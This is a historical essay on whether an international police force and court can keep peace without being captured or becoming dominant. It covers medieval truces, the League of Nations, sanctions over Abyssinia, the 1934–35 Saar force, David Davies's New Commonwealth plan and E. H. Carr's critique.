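# Can an International Police Force and Court Keep the Peace Without Becoming an Instrument of Power?

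## What a world police force and court would have to do

An international police force is an armed body that acts on behalf of many states to stop any one of them from attacking another. Most plans for such a force include a court or council that decides who attacked whom. *Peace Enforcement*, Possony's 1946 history of such schemes, traces the idea to French bishops of the eleventh century, who limited when nobles could fight and sent troops against those who ignored the limits. Governments have tried versions of it on a world scale twice, with the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second. Others have since proposed comparable authorities for dangerous technologies, first nuclear weapons and more recently powerful AI.

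A world police force and court would have a much narrower job than a world government. They would deal with interstate violence, meaning an armed attack by one state on another, but not with civil war or repression within a state. Collective security commits all members to act against any member that attacks another, whereas an ordinary alliance is directed against states outside it. Peace enforcement uses force against a state or armed group without its consent, to stop or reverse an attack. Peacekeeping places lightly armed troops between parties that have agreed to their presence. People often confuse the two, but a peacekeeping unit can be small because both sides want it there, while a force that enforces peace has to be able to win a war.

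### Capture and domination

A body that strong could become an instrument of power in two ways. The first is capture, in which one state or group controls the body, openly or secretly, for its own ends. The second is domination, in which the body itself rules the states and people it exists to protect.

The Holy Alliance, the league of monarchs that formed after Napoleon's defeat, is an early case of capture. Prince Metternich of Austria directed it for 33 years, until the revolts of 1848 drove him out of the country. Time's *Freedom from Attack*, a wartime survey of plans for policing the world, described the Alliance as "despotic use of international force by a club of contented war-winners" and blamed it for the bad reputation that international policing had well into the twentieth century. Metternich and his partners had founded the Alliance and supplied its troops, so they did not have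 to take over a neutral institution.

Dante offers the clearest early model of domination. In the fourteenth century he proposed to end war by setting one monarch over all other princes, since princes of equal rank have nobody above them to settle their quarrels. As Possony notes, this only works if the monarch is stronger than any other prince. Such a monarch would be too strong for any prince to use for his own purposes, but also too strong for any prince to refuse. Dante's contemporary Pierre Dubois thought people who wanted a universal monarchy were of unsound mind, because setting one up and maintaining it would take continuous wars. He preferred a league whose members would pool their troops against an aggressor.

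Protecting the body against capture tends to increase the danger that it will dominate everyone, and vice versa. If it depends on its members for soldiers and money, it can do little that its largest suppliers dislike, which guards against domination but leaves it open to capture. If it has its own troops and revenue, the large suppliers lose their hold on it, but so do all the other states. Both dangers could also occur at once, because a clique that gained control of a very strong independent force could rule everybody else.

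### Reliable and effective

The body may also fail to do its job. Morgenthau (1963), in *The Political Conditions for an International Police Force*, set two requirements for any police force, domestic or international. It must be reliable, meaning loyal to the political authorities and in agreement with their conceptions of law and justice. It must also be effective, which depends on how its power compares with that of likely lawbreakers. He thought an unreliable force could never be effective, but a reliable one might still be too weak.

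A police force has to be strong enough to defeat those who break the peace, however impartial it is. According to Possony, Archbishop Aimon of Bourges led several expeditions against rebellious knights in the eleventh century, and large numbers of priests fought in his army to keep the enterprise just and disinterested. A group of knights who were better at fighting destroyed the army and killed 700 clerics.

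A domestic police force usually meets both requirements. Its officers grew up under the law they enforce, are paid by the government that makes it, and mostly agree that crimes such as burglary are wrong. The people they arrest act alone or in small groups and have few weapons. A gang that beats one patrol still has to face the rest of the force, and then the army. But ordinary policing stops working where officers belong to one side of a conflict between communities, or where a drug cartel has more firepower than the police.

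It is hard to make an international police force reliable because its soldiers are already loyal to their own countries. Wells (1943), in *Lawful Power*, considered the basic problem of such a force political for this reason, since nationalism rather than any wider loyalty had held the Allied peoples together against the Axis. In the introduction to his translation of Rousseau's *A Lasting Peace through the Federation of Europe* (1917), C. E. Vaughan saw no chance that the subjects of Britain, Germany or Russia would fight their own countrymen because a federal parliament told them to. He didn't trust them to stand aside while others did the fighting, either.

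Vaughan wrote this in the middle of the First World War. His first test is probably stricter than necessary, since a commander could leave the accused state's soldiers out of the operation. But soldiers from other countries would still have to risk their lives for a country that may mean nothing to them, under a reading of the law that their own governments may reject.

Effective enforcement is hard because the likely lawbreakers include the best-armed states. James Madison faced a smaller version of this problem when the drafters of the American constitution considered letting the union use force against a disobedient state. According to Possony, Madison argued that force should fall on individuals, because using it against a whole state would lead to war and destroy the union. He doubted that the nation's entire resources could subdue Massachusetts if a few neighbours helped it, since a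 compact territory at the edge of the country is easy to defend. The Union eventually compelled its southern states to remain, but only by fighting a civil war, which supports Madison's prediction of war even though the Union won and survived.

Rousseau argued in 1756 that a general league could overpower any European prince, because none held more than a fraction of the continent's power and even two or three in alliance would command less than half of it. Vaughan replied that this was no longer true by 1917, when power was concentrated in about six governments. He thought Germany and Austria could have fought the rest of Europe with a reasonable chance of success. Nuclear weapons have since weakened Rousseau's argument further, because a state that has them can threaten its opponents with ruin, however many there are.

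Even where a league's combined forces outnumber an aggressor's, its advantage depends on every member taking part. Suppose ten states have equal armies and one of them attacks a neighbour. If all the others respond, the attacker faces nine armies. But if two friends join the attacker and four other states decide that the quarrel doesn't concern them, three armies face three. This helps show why Morgenthau made effectiveness depend on reliability.

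His two requirements are incomplete because they cover only the relation between a force and the authority above it, and a bad authority can have a force that meets both. Troops loyal to Metternich and strong enough to put down a revolt would have met them. To keep the peace without becoming an instrument of power, a body needs something more, and the usual proposals are limits on what it can do and a judge it does not control.

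### Where the soldiers come from, and who judges

There are three main ways to raise the force. The oldest uses national contingents, which states lend to the international body but still pay and train and can recall. Possony describes a treaty for "universal peace" of October 1518 in which Francis I of France, Henry VIII of England and Charles I of Spain agreed to something like this. If one ruler attacked another and diplomacy failed, the others would declare themselves his enemies after a month and invade a month later, each at his own expense. The arrangement fell apart within about a year, when Charles became emperor, and in 1521 Cardinal Wolsey, one of its designers, made a secret alliance with Charles against France. Time magazine criticized modern plans of this type for the same weakness, arguing that they differed little from an old-fashioned alliance because no national army would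 march without its own government's consent.

An authorised coalition is a group of states that fights under its own command with the permission of the United Nations Security Council. Each of the Council's five permanent members can veto that permission. A coalition can more easily fight effectively because its members bring armies whose soldiers already train and fight together, but it is harder to control. States that volunteer for a war are likely to have a stake in how it ends, and the Council does not command their generals after giving permission.

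A standing force is a permanent one that the international body itself recruits, pays and commands. Its soldiers would owe allegiance to no state, "in theory at least", as Time put it. The force would have to be enormously strong unless the nations disarmed, and that strength revives the fear of domination, which is central to the economist Thomas Schelling's analysis of such a force. Time reported that wartime planners mostly favoured a standing force with national armies and navies in reserve.

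U Thant, then Secretary-General of the United Nations, said in 1963 that he had no doubt the world should eventually have an international police force. According to *International Policing and International Relations* (2012), resistance to such a force comes from the state system itself, which rests on sovereignty and a sharp distinction between domestic and international affairs, and treats policing as domestic.

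Somebody has to decide who broke the rule, however a body raises its soldiers. In many French and German dioceses of the eleventh and twelfth centuries, judges of the peace (*iudices pacis*) determined whether someone had violated the truce, and a separate body, the *communitas pacis*, carried out their decisions. The separation matters because a commander who also names the culprit can name whomever he already wanted to fight. If the court is independent, a state that wants to misuse the force has to win over the judges as well as the generals, and the judges have to give reasons that other people can check. A court could also hear complaints against the force itself.

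A court is a real but limited safeguard, because governments usually help choose its judges. It also needs compulsory jurisdiction, the power to hear a case against a state without that state's consent to the particular case. Otherwise, an attacker can decline to appear.

### Saint-Pierre, Rousseau and Kant

Three eighteenth-century writers worked out most of the positions people still take. The abbé de Saint-Pierre published his plan for perpetual peace at Utrecht, where he was secretary to one of the French negotiators as the War of the Spanish Succession was ending. Article IV, as Possony quotes it, fixed every frontier in Europe where it then lay. Under Article VIII, the league would make war on any sovereign who took up arms before the league had declared war, or who defied a judgment of its senate, until it had disarmed him. It would also make war on any sovereign who refused to join,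 until he joined or lost his possessions, so membership was voluntary only for the founders. Frederick II of Prussia mocked the plan to Voltaire for lacking "the consent of Europe."

Rousseau condensed the plan into five articles and then wrote a separate criticism of it. Spector (2008), in *Le Projet de paix perpétuelle*, points out that it is hard to say how much of the condensed version is his own. Rousseau thought that princes would fight to prevent the league's creation, but that if it existed for a single day they would defend it and it would last for ever. They thought it was in their interest to answer to nobody, although their real interest lay in peace. A league could not protect a prince from rebellion without also protecting his subjects from him, and no prince would accept that. Without agreement, only force could create the league. Rousseau admired an earlier plan that the Duc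 de Sully credited to Henry IV of France, who did mean to raise armies for it, but he saw that a secret hope of humbling the House of Austria lay behind it. Possony leaves open whether Sully's story is true. If it is, the project was partly meant from the beginning to serve one power against another.

Kant worried instead about what a successful world power would do. In *Perpetual Peace*, he hoped for a peace that rests on a balance between vigorous, competing states. He rejected the peace of a despotism, including a world monarchy, which weakens every power and stands "on the graveyard of freedom." His second definitive article founds the law of nations on a federation of free states, and his fifth preliminary article forbids any state to interfere by force with the constitution or government of another. Classics of Strategy's *Kant and the Birth of Modern Idealism* describes a federation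 whose members protect each other against outside attack and stay out of each other's internal disputes. This mandate is much narrower than Saint-Pierre's and guards well against domination. However, it leaves the protecting to the states themselves, so Vaughan's doubt about whose soldiers will actually fight applies fully.

### Five questions

One can compare bodies as different as a league of princes and a modern inspectorate by asking the same five questions of each. Rousseau's five articles are a convenient example on which to try these questions.

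1. Who orders force? Apparently the Diet, a permanent congress of the princes' delegates. The articles mention no separate commander.
2. Who supplies and pays? All the members, who arm together and fight at common expense, with the treaty setting each one's contribution.
3. Who decides that a rule was broken? The Diet again, so the same delegates judge the case and direct the war. The grounds are broad, too: a prince who had only made preparations for war could find all of Europe marching against him.
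4. What lies outside the body's powers? Very little. The delegates may adopt whatever they think will benefit Europe, provisionally by a bare majority and permanently, after five years, by three quarters. Rousseau also lists among the benefits to princes a guarantee against rebellion by their own subjects, which has nothing to do with one state attacking another. Mandate expansion, the growth of a body's tasks beyond its original ones, would hardly be necessary, because the original ones already cover almost everything.
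5. Who can stop it? A large enough minority of delegates could keep a measure from becoming permanent, but no member may leave. Any change to the five articles needs unanimous consent, so a single prince who does well out of the arrangement can block its reform.

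## The League of Nations and its one successful force

Four years before the First World War, Theodore Roosevelt argued in his Nobel lecture, *International Peace* (1910), that the court at The Hague could do little because it had no police to carry out its decrees. He wanted the great powers "honestly bent on peace" to form a League of Peace, keep the peace among themselves, and stop others from breaking it, by force if necessary. Until then, he said, every nation should stay armed, as an honest man does in a wild community without police.

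Roosevelt didn't explain who would decide which powers were honest. Presumably they would have chosen themselves, as the members of the Holy Alliance did. Root, his former Secretary of State, called an international police force "a counsel of perfection" and thought the world was not ready for one.

In 1915 a group of Americans under former president William Howard Taft founded the League to Enforce Peace, which gave the idea a more precise form. George G. Wilson (1915) summarised its platform in *Arbitration Before Action*. Members would take legal disputes to a tribunal and all others to a council of conciliation. If a member went to war without doing so, the rest would jointly use their economic and military forces against it.

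The force was meant only to make states submit their disputes to a hearing before fighting over them. After the hearing, a state could reject the result and go to war, and the platform did not require anyone to stop it. This was a large gap, but it had a decent reason. Outsiders can usually tell whether a government has submitted its case, while they may argue for years about who owns a province. A league that enforces only the duty to submit disputes needs less agreement among its members and gives its judges less power to abuse. The drafters of the League of Nations kept much of this approach.

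### The force that France wanted

Léon Bourgeois, a former French prime minister, wanted much more. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) says his committee called for an international force or, failing that, national contingents at the League's service. A permanent international staff would organise their training, carry out any military action the League approved, and check members' armaments.

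The staff was probably the most important part. The Allies had fought Germany for more than three years before they agreed on a common commander in France. Without a staff, a League army would have had to start planning after an attack had begun.

The commission that drafted the League's Covenant in Paris rejected the French amendments, whose wording M. Florence Wilson gives in *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace*. One would have set up "an international control" of troops and armaments and provided for a permanent international force. Another would have created a permanent organisation to plan military and naval measures and put them into effect immediately in an emergency. France pressed for this organisation until the final session on 28 April 1919. It got only Article 9, which created a permanent commission that could advise the League's Council on military questions but had no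 initiative of its own.

President Woodrow Wilson and Lord Robert Cecil, the British delegate, led the opposition. Wilson argued that the American public would not accept foreign inspection of its military, and Lopez-Claros and colleagues report that Cecil shared this objection. *Formal commission is established on the League of Nations* adds that neither Congress nor Parliament would give up the power to decide when and where its troops fought. Both delegations also suspected that France wanted a permanent armed coalition against Germany.

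That suspicion had some basis. According to a February 1919 press report held by the National Library of New Zealand, France wanted Britain and America to keep trained armies ready to sail to its defence within fourteen days. France would also have dominated any force on the continent, since the peace treaty limited Germany's army to 100,000 men. But Wilson and Cecil would probably have refused even a neutral force, because their objection about Congress and Parliament applies to it equally. During a debate on voting rights, Cecil insisted that the League should not be able to give orders to a state's soldiers without that state's consent.

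The American Senate rejected the treaty, even though its likely objections had strongly influenced the negotiators in Paris. The League therefore had no army, and the United States was not a member. France revived the idea of a League force at the disarmament conference of 1932, again without success.

### From a dispute to sanctions

The Covenant took effect in January 1920. Each member had one vote in the Assembly, while the smaller Council had permanent seats for the great powers. Most decisions in either body needed unanimity. The Office of the Historian's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* contains the full text. A dispute was supposed to proceed as follows.

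1. Under Article 10, members promised to respect each other's territory and independence and to preserve them against external aggression. If an attack came or threatened, the Council would "advise" on how to keep this promise.
2. Under Article 11, any member could have the Secretary-General summon the Council over a war or a threat of war.
3. Under Article 12, members had to take any dangerous dispute to arbitration, to a court or to the Council. They could not go to war until three months after the ruling or report, and the Council had six months to produce its report.
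4. Articles 13 and 14 covered legal disputes, such as the meaning of a treaty. Members promised to carry out rulings and not to attack a state that complied with one. A new Permanent Court of International Justice would hear cases, but only those that the parties submitted to it.
5. Under Article 15, the Council investigated the other disputes, or passed them to the Assembly. If everyone on the Council except the disputants agreed on a report, members could not go to war with a party that followed its recommendations. If they disagreed, each member could do whatever it considered necessary for "right and justice."
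6. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of Articles 12, 13 or 15 committed an act of war against all the others. They had to cut off all trade, finance and personal contact with it immediately. The Council would recommend what forces each government should contribute, but it could not order a government to send them.

These rules left some wars legal. If two members quarrelled over a province and the Council split over its report, either could wait three months and invade without triggering Article 16. The invader would still break its promise under Article 10, but the sanctions didn't cover that article. When the drafters added the clause on a divided Council, Bourgeois complained that the whole idea of obligation had disappeared and that states would need separate alliances. The Greek delegate had suggested letting a large majority of the Council bind the parties, such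 as four of the five great powers and three of the four smaller ones. The British and American delegates opposed any such rule.

The Covenant did guard well against domination. Florence Wilson notes that the word "external" in Article 10 meant that the League could not suppress national movements inside its member states. The Council also could not make recommendations on matters it found to be within a state's domestic jurisdiction. Unlike Rousseau's proposed league, the League of Nations did not have the task of protecting princes from their own subjects.

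Article 16 did not settle who would decide whether a breach had occurred. *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, a law review article from the 1920s, recounts the members' argument over this. Edvard Beneš of Czechoslovakia thought the Council alone should decide and should order members to apply sanctions. The Dutch delegate wanted each state to judge for itself, and Cecil supported him. Small states had reason to fear automatic sanctions, since they might suffer most from them. The Swedish government warned that a great power under blockade might occupy a smaller neighbour to protect its own trade.

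The Dutch view prevailed. In 1921 the Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions, which Papers Past's *Economic Sanctions* reproduces from a newspaper of December 1935. The fourth made it the duty of each member "to decide for itself" whether a breach had occurred. The Council could give a reasoned opinion, recommend a starting date and propose a joint plan. Sanctions could begin mildly and become stricter, although Article 16 required members to end all trade immediately. The Assembly meant these rules to apply only until members ratified amendments to the article. The amendments never came into force, so the rules still applied in 1935.

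A government that decided a breach had occurred still had a treaty duty to act. But it made that decision knowing what it would lose by imposing sanctions, which gave it a reason to find no breach or to do as little as possible about one.

### Italy's attack on Abyssinia

Great powers found it easier to invoke Article 16 against small states than against each other. When Yugoslav troops crossed into Albania in 1921, the British prime minister asked the Council to meet and agree on measures under the article. In 1923 a crisis between Greece and Italy over the island of Corfu might also have led the Council to apply the article, but a conference of ambassadors settled the dispute, so the Council did not have to act.

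Japan began occupying Manchuria in September 1931, but the Assembly did not find against Japan until February 1933. Members treated the invasion as a dispute under Article 15, so no sanctions followed. Japan kept Manchuria and gave notice that it would leave the League.

The League moved much faster when Italy invaded Abyssinia, now Ethiopia, on 3 October 1935. Abyssinia had been a member since 1923. Four days after the invasion, the other members of the Council found that Italy had violated Article 12. Each government then had to decide for itself whether to apply sanctions, and fifty of the fifty-four members agreed. Austria, Hungary, Albania and Italy itself refused.

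The procedure for judging a breach worked, although it looks very weak as written. It helped that the facts were simple. Italy had sent a large army across a border, and few governments could deny it.

Members stopped selling arms to Italy and lending it money, stopped buying Italian goods, and banned the export of certain raw materials. They did not ban oil or coal. Oil mattered most, because Italy's trucks, aircraft and warships needed it and Italy produced very little. The serious argument against an oil embargo was that the United States exported a lot of oil and did not belong to the League, so American companies might have replaced whatever members withheld. That argument did not apply to the Suez Canal, which Britain left open to Italian troopships. An 1888 treaty guaranteed free passage, which gave Britain a legal reason, but closing the canal would also have risked a war with Italy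 that Britain didn't want.

Britain and France were more worried about Germany. Hitler had openly begun to rearm, and both governments hoped to keep Mussolini as a partner against him. In December 1935 Samuel Hoare, the British foreign secretary, and Pierre Laval, the French prime minister, secretly agreed on a plan to end the war by giving Italy a large part of Abyssinia. Italy would also have gained economic control of a further area, and Abyssinia would have gained an outlet to the sea. Newspapers revealed the plan within days. The British public was outraged and Hoare resigned, but the push for an oil embargo weakened and the League never imposed one.

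Italian troops took the capital, Addis Ababa, in May 1936, and the League lifted its sanctions on 15 July. Italy didn't give notice of withdrawal until December 1937, and it kept paying its contributions to the League's budget until its membership ended two years later.

Britain and France put their own interests ahead of the rule after the finding of aggression, when members had to choose sanctions. Both governments accepted that Italy had broken the Covenant and joined the embargoes, but they kept the pressure below the level that might have stopped the war or provoked Italy into attacking them. The Council never recommended military contributions under Article 16.

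A stronger court would not have helped much, since the verdict was already correct. Beneš's rule might have helped slightly, but Britain and France both had permanent seats on the Council and could have blocked its decisions. Bourgeois's force would have needed their troops, or at least their consent, and they were unwilling even to close a canal. I would count this as a quiet form of capture, because the League could do so little without Britain and France that they did not need to give it orders.

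Hoare and Laval faced a dilemma, because Germany was a greater danger than Italy and they could not be sure of beating both. But their compromise failed to save Abyssinia or to keep Italy from becoming Germany's ally.

### The Saar force

Less than a year before the invasion, Italian soldiers had served as the League's police in the Saar, a coal-mining region on the border between France and Germany. Under the peace treaty, a League commission governed the region for fifteen years, after which the inhabitants would vote on whether to join Germany, join France or stay under the League. As the vote approached, many people feared disorder. Germany and France agreed to let in foreign troops, and on 8 December 1934 the Council unanimously approved a force.

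Much of the diplomacy took place beforehand. The Star (Christchurch) (1934) reported that Britain had privately approached possible contributors and that Switzerland had declined. Hansard (1934) records that by 10 December the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, could tell the House of Commons that the Netherlands and Sweden would join Britain and Italy. Britain sent about 1,500 men, Italy 1,300, and Sweden and the Netherlands roughly 250 each.

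The national contingents had one commander, the British Major General John Brind, who answered to the League's commission in the Saar. According to a working paper by the United Nations Secretariat, the four governments covered what their soldiers would have cost at home, and a fund from France, Germany and the Saar covered transport and other extra expenses. France and Germany, the two countries with most at stake in the vote, therefore helped to pay for the force but supplied no troops.

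That separation improved on earlier practice. In Upper Silesia, which Germany and Poland both claimed, France had supplied ten of the sixteen battalions that supervised the vote after the war, as well as their commander-in-chief. France had a strong interest in keeping the region's industry out of German hands.

Papers Past's *Saar Plebiscite* describes British troops parading through Saarbrücken with their rifles slung and bayonets sheathed, whistling while two bands played. Brind told British reporters that he wanted his soldiers to disturb the population as little as possible. Local Nazi leaders called the troops a new army of occupation and tried to organise a boycott, but it failed. Lopez-Claros and colleagues quote F. P. Walters, a historian of the League, who wrote that all fear of disorder ended when the troops arrived and that they never had to use their weapons. In January 1935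 about nine in ten voters chose Germany, and the League handed the territory over.

Consent made such a small force possible. The League already governed the Saar, so the troops didn't have to overrule a hostile government, and neither Germany nor France tried to keep them out. At worst they would have faced riots. If the German or French army had marched in, 3,300 men could not have stopped it. The United Nations also relied on consent when it sent a force to Suez in 1956.

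The task was also short. The soldiers arrived in December for a vote in January, and the contributing governments could expect few casualties and a quick return. Governments can lend a battalion for a few weeks much more easily than they can commit it to a war with no known end.

Finally, no great power opposed the operation. Germany expected to win the vote, so it had good reason to want an orderly one. Nobody knows whether Hitler would have accepted defeat, and the force might have looked less successful if he had lost.

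Even this kind of policing was fragile. In an earlier attempt, in 1920, the Council planned to send about 1,800 men to police a vote in Vilna, which Poland and Lithuania both claimed. According to the United Nations paper, the League dropped the plan after Switzerland refused to let the contingents cross its territory.

None of the conditions in the Saar exists when a force has to stop an invasion. The invader doesn't consent, nobody can promise the soldiers a date for going home, and the force has to defeat an army. Italy sent several hundred thousand men to Abyssinia, and even a force a hundred times the size of Brind's might not have stopped them.

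The Italian contingent shows how much the loyalty of such troops depends on the task. British Paramount News' *Troops Arrive in Saar* (1934) showed Mussolini reviewing the men before they left Rome. That same month, other Italian troops fought Abyssinian soldiers at Walwal, near the border with Italian Somaliland, in a clash that Mussolini later used to justify his invasion. The men in the Saar could be loyal to both the League and Italy because the two wanted the same thing there. If the League had ordered them to Abyssinia, Mussolini would have called them home.

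## The New Commonwealth plan for a police force and an equity tribunal

David Davies wanted an international force whose troops no national leader, such as Mussolini, could recall. He was the heir to a Welsh coal fortune, a Liberal politician and a former aide to Lloyd George, and he entered the House of Lords in 1932. He cited the Saar force as evidence that his ideas could work, but his own plan was much larger, and he had set it out several years earlier in the 700-page *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* (1930). The Spectator (1930) noted that Léon Bourgeois had pressed for the same principle in Paris.

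In 1932 Davies founded the New Commonwealth Society to promote the plan and paid a large part of the society's costs. According to Lawry's *Solving the ‘Problem’ of the Twentieth Century* (2022), the society recruited prominent people rather than a mass membership and had only 2,000 members in 1937. Winston Churchill became president of its British section in 1936. Albert Einstein and the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen were also members.

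### Who would hold the heavy weapons

A government needs less powerful weapons to keep order at home than to attack a neighbour. Davies based his proposed police force on this observation, which he called the principle of differentiation. States would keep infantry, machine guns and field artillery, in agreed quantities. They would hand over their military aircraft, tanks, submarines, poison gas, heavy artillery and newer warships to the international police. The Treaty of Versailles had already set roughly these limits on Germany's weapons, and Davies wanted to apply them to every state.

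He preferred that states hand their weapons to the police force rather than abolish them. If every state scraps its bombers, one that secretly keeps fifty can terrorise the rest, but those fifty are worth much less if the police have a thousand. Aberystwyth University's summary of *The Problem of the Twentieth Century* explains that the force would be superior because it had advanced weapons that no state possessed. It could therefore be much smaller than the armies it might have to fight.

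This was a clever answer to the problem of effectiveness, but it assumed that states would not build new weapons. In a Lords debate of April 1934, the Lord Chairman argued that any industrial country could become a formidable military power given a little time (Hansard 1934). The police would have to strike immediately and occupy its territory. That would take far more soldiers than a bombing raid.

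Davies considered having states supply quotas of troops in a crisis, or having the international authority maintain a permanent army, navy and air force. He chose to combine the two, with a permanent force that could react quickly and national quotas to reinforce it. He told the Lords that recruitment would be easy, since the French Foreign Legion found men in every country in Europe. Licensed arms firms would supply only the force.

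Both sides in the debate cited the Allied command of 1918. Davies thought it proved that national armies could fight under one commander. The government's spokesman, who had served on the Allied staff at Versailles, remembered an earlier scheme for a joint reserve of six British and twelve French divisions. The governments approved it, but the British and French commanders-in-chief refused to supply their divisions. Because these were close allies facing the same enemy, the episode is good evidence against relying on quotas, though weaker evidence against a permanent force, which would not have to ask anyone for divisions.

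Lawry describes a force led by a "high constable", with other constables under him for the navy, air force, artillery and chemical weapons. The great powers would at first take turns filling the top post, and later it would go to the best candidate. The high constable would answer to an executive committee with permanent seats for the great powers and rotating seats for smaller states. His headquarters and arsenal would be in Palestine, with further bases in places such as Gibraltar and Panama.

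Britain governed Palestine and Gibraltar, and the United States controlled the Panama Canal. The police would thus have started out on territory held by two of the world's most contented powers, under an officer from a great power. Lawry adds that Palestine was already suffering political violence and was a terrible place to stockpile weapons.

The plan also had little protection against domination. The Lord Chairman compared the force to the Praetorian Guard, the bodyguard that installed and removed Roman emperors. If the League's Council overruled its commander in wartime, the commander might decide that the politicians did not understand the situation and take over. Nobody could have stopped him, because states would have had only light weapons. Davies's safeguards were the executive's authority and a national reserve that was deliberately kept too weak to defeat the permanent force.

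By 1934 he was willing to begin with Europe alone, since bombers could fly only a few hundred miles. He also argued that the scheme could survive the absence of a great power, because Europe's 23 smaller states together paid nearly as much into the League's budget as its four great powers did. But a state's share of the budget is a poor measure of how well it can fight.

### The French plan and Einstein's objections

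France put a related scheme before the Disarmament Conference at Geneva in 1932. Time's *Arms for Disarmament* lists what André Tardieu, the French war minister, offered to place at the League's disposal if other states did the same. The offer included long-range artillery, large submarines, warships above 10,000 tons or with guns of more than eight inches, and civil aircraft that could serve in war. The League would also have its own heavy bombers and a police force. The plan also called for compulsory arbitration and stronger sanctions.

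Édouard Herriot's government presented a revised version in November. The armies of continental Europe would become militias of briefly trained citizens, which are better at defending a country than at invading one. Each state would also set aside better-armed contingents for the League.

Einstein welcomed the plan in a statement of 18 November, quoted by Lopez-Claros and colleagues. He agreed that only an international police force should have really effective weapons, and he praised France for its willingness to give up unlimited sovereignty. But he objected to forming the police from national units that depended on their own governments, and thought that both officers and men should be international. He also opposed the militias, because they would train whole populations in military thinking and teach the young an obsolete and dangerous spirit. He said that no advanced country would ask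 every citizen to serve as a policeman for a time.

His objection to national units matters more for keeping the peace, since a government can recall its contingent. National contingents are also slow. In a Commons debate in December 1935 (Hansard, 1935), the Conservative MP Alan Lennox-Boyd asked when they should mobilise. Mobilising at the first threat might provoke the attack, but waiting for the attack would lose the advantage of speed.

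Hamilton Kerr, another Conservative, had the opposite worry from Einstein's. He feared that the League's contingents would swear allegiance to an international authority while stationed in their own countries, outside the control of their parliaments. Davies's permanent force would have met Einstein's objection but made Kerr's much stronger. Davies's reserves would still have been national units.

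The objection to militias is mostly about education, and it is harder to weigh because a country of half-trained citizens may be less able to start a war, even if it is more inclined to.

Lopez-Claros and colleagues think the French plan had little chance because it would have required the great powers to rewrite the Covenant. They also suggest that France partly wanted to keep Germany tied to the restrictions of Versailles. Germany left the League in 1933.

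### Why one court was not enough

The charge that France wanted a police force to guard its gains applies to any force that enforces existing treaties. Hungary had lost about two thirds of its territory under the Treaty of Trianon. If it sued Romania in the Permanent Court of International Justice to recover a district, Romania could cite the treaty and win. The court would have ruled correctly, but Hungarians would still think the frontier was unjust, and a police force would then protect it indefinitely.

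Domestic courts apply unfair laws too, but a parliament can change those laws. There was no world parliament to change international law. Article 19 of the Covenant allowed the Assembly to advise members to reconsider treaties that had become inapplicable, but the Assembly could not make them do so. Davies therefore wanted an "equity tribunal" alongside the court. The court would say what the law was, and the tribunal would decide what settlement was fair, even if this meant changing a treaty or moving a frontier.

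In *The New Commonwealth*, a newspaper article of May 1939, Davies explained how a case would proceed. The League's Council would first try to negotiate a settlement. If that failed, the dispute would go automatically to the tribunal, which would gather the evidence and recommend a just settlement to the Assembly.

The plan had some precedents. In 1935 Geoffrey Mander, the Liberal MP who introduced the Commons debate, cited the Åland Islands, which both Finland and Sweden claimed. An expert commission worked out a settlement that both countries accepted. Davies cited the Lytton Commission, whose report on Manchuria the Assembly adopted unanimously. The report was not carried out, which Mander blamed on the lack of a police force.

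In Lawry's account of the original plan, the tribunal makes rulings and the police enforce them, but by 1939 Davies wrote only of recommendations. If the tribunal awarded Hungary a Romanian district and Romania refused to leave, a binding ruling would require the police to attack Romania, which had attacked nobody. The government's spokesman made this point in the Lords, saying he saw very little difference between a state using force as an instrument of policy and an international body doing the same, since some people would object to every new frontier and war would follow.

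If the tribunal can only recommend, the police do not have to start a war to enforce its decisions. But Romania can then keep the district even if the tribunal favours Hungary, and the police have to defend Romania if Hungary tries to take it, so the old settlement still stays in place. Davies could have a force that only stops attacks or one that also imposes just frontiers, but the second job is much larger and gives whoever controls the force far more power over everyone else. A recommendation might still have been useful, since an impartial finding in Hungary's favour would have made it harder for Romania's friends to support Romania.

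### Carr's criticism

E. H. Carr, a former British diplomat, published the most famous attack on this way of thinking in *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939). He held a professorship at Aberystwyth that Davies's family had endowed. Carr argued that law in any society reflects the interests of its dominant group. In international politics, he argued, that group was the satisfied powers, chiefly Britain and France, which already had most of what they wanted. They spoke of peace and order, and sincerely believed that keeping them benefited everyone. In *The Prospects of a New International Order*, a reprinted chapter of the book, Carr (2016) associates the age of British hegemony with the easy assumption that what was good for one was good for all.

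If Carr is right, the system will serve the interests of the states that wrote the treaties even if no one plots to capture it and the judges and soldiers who apply and enforce the law are honest.

Davies agreed with much of this, which is why he wanted the equity tribunal. But Carr did not think judges could settle political disputes by appealing to fairness, because states did not agree on what was fair. One government would cite the language people spoke in a province, another its need for a defensible frontier, and a third its access to the sea. A tribunal that ranked these claims would be making policy. The Spectator (1939) thought Carr's chapters on international law should be compulsory reading for anyone tempted by "amateur projects of world-order."

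The method of appointment strengthens Carr's criticism. In his 1939 article Davies said that the Council and the Assembly would choose the tribunal's members for their experience and integrity, and that the members would cut themselves off from the politics of their own countries. But by then Germany, Japan and Italy, the three great powers that most wanted to change the map, had all announced their departure from the League. They would have had no vote on the judges, while Britain and France had permanent seats on the Council. Even scrupulously fair judges would have struggled to convince them. Davies said that outsiders could join his system at any time on equal terms, but others would already have chosen the court's members.

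A satisfied power might not have obeyed the tribunal either. During the Commons debate, the Labour speaker Frederick Montague mentioned Japan's crowded farmland and Australia's empty spaces, and suggested that Britain should face the problem in time. Other members asked twice whether Labour wanted to give Australia to the Japanese. He denied it, and another MP proposed sending Japan books on birth control. Lennox-Boyd asked Mander whether he would let a two-thirds vote on oil sanctions bind the British government. These MPs were only discussing the idea of a tribunal, and most of them spoke warmly of international justice. They seem unlikely to have handed over territory because a tribunal of seven or eight foreigners ordered it.

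Davies's strongest reply would be that the police might have been able to compel Britain to comply if it had already surrendered its bombers and tanks. The plan therefore depended on Britain disarming before it knew what the tribunal would decide. Davies expected states to disarm willingly once the police could protect them, as private citizens had stopped carrying weapons when the constable arrived. But a state could lose a province in the tribunal, and private citizens seldom risk a comparable loss in court.

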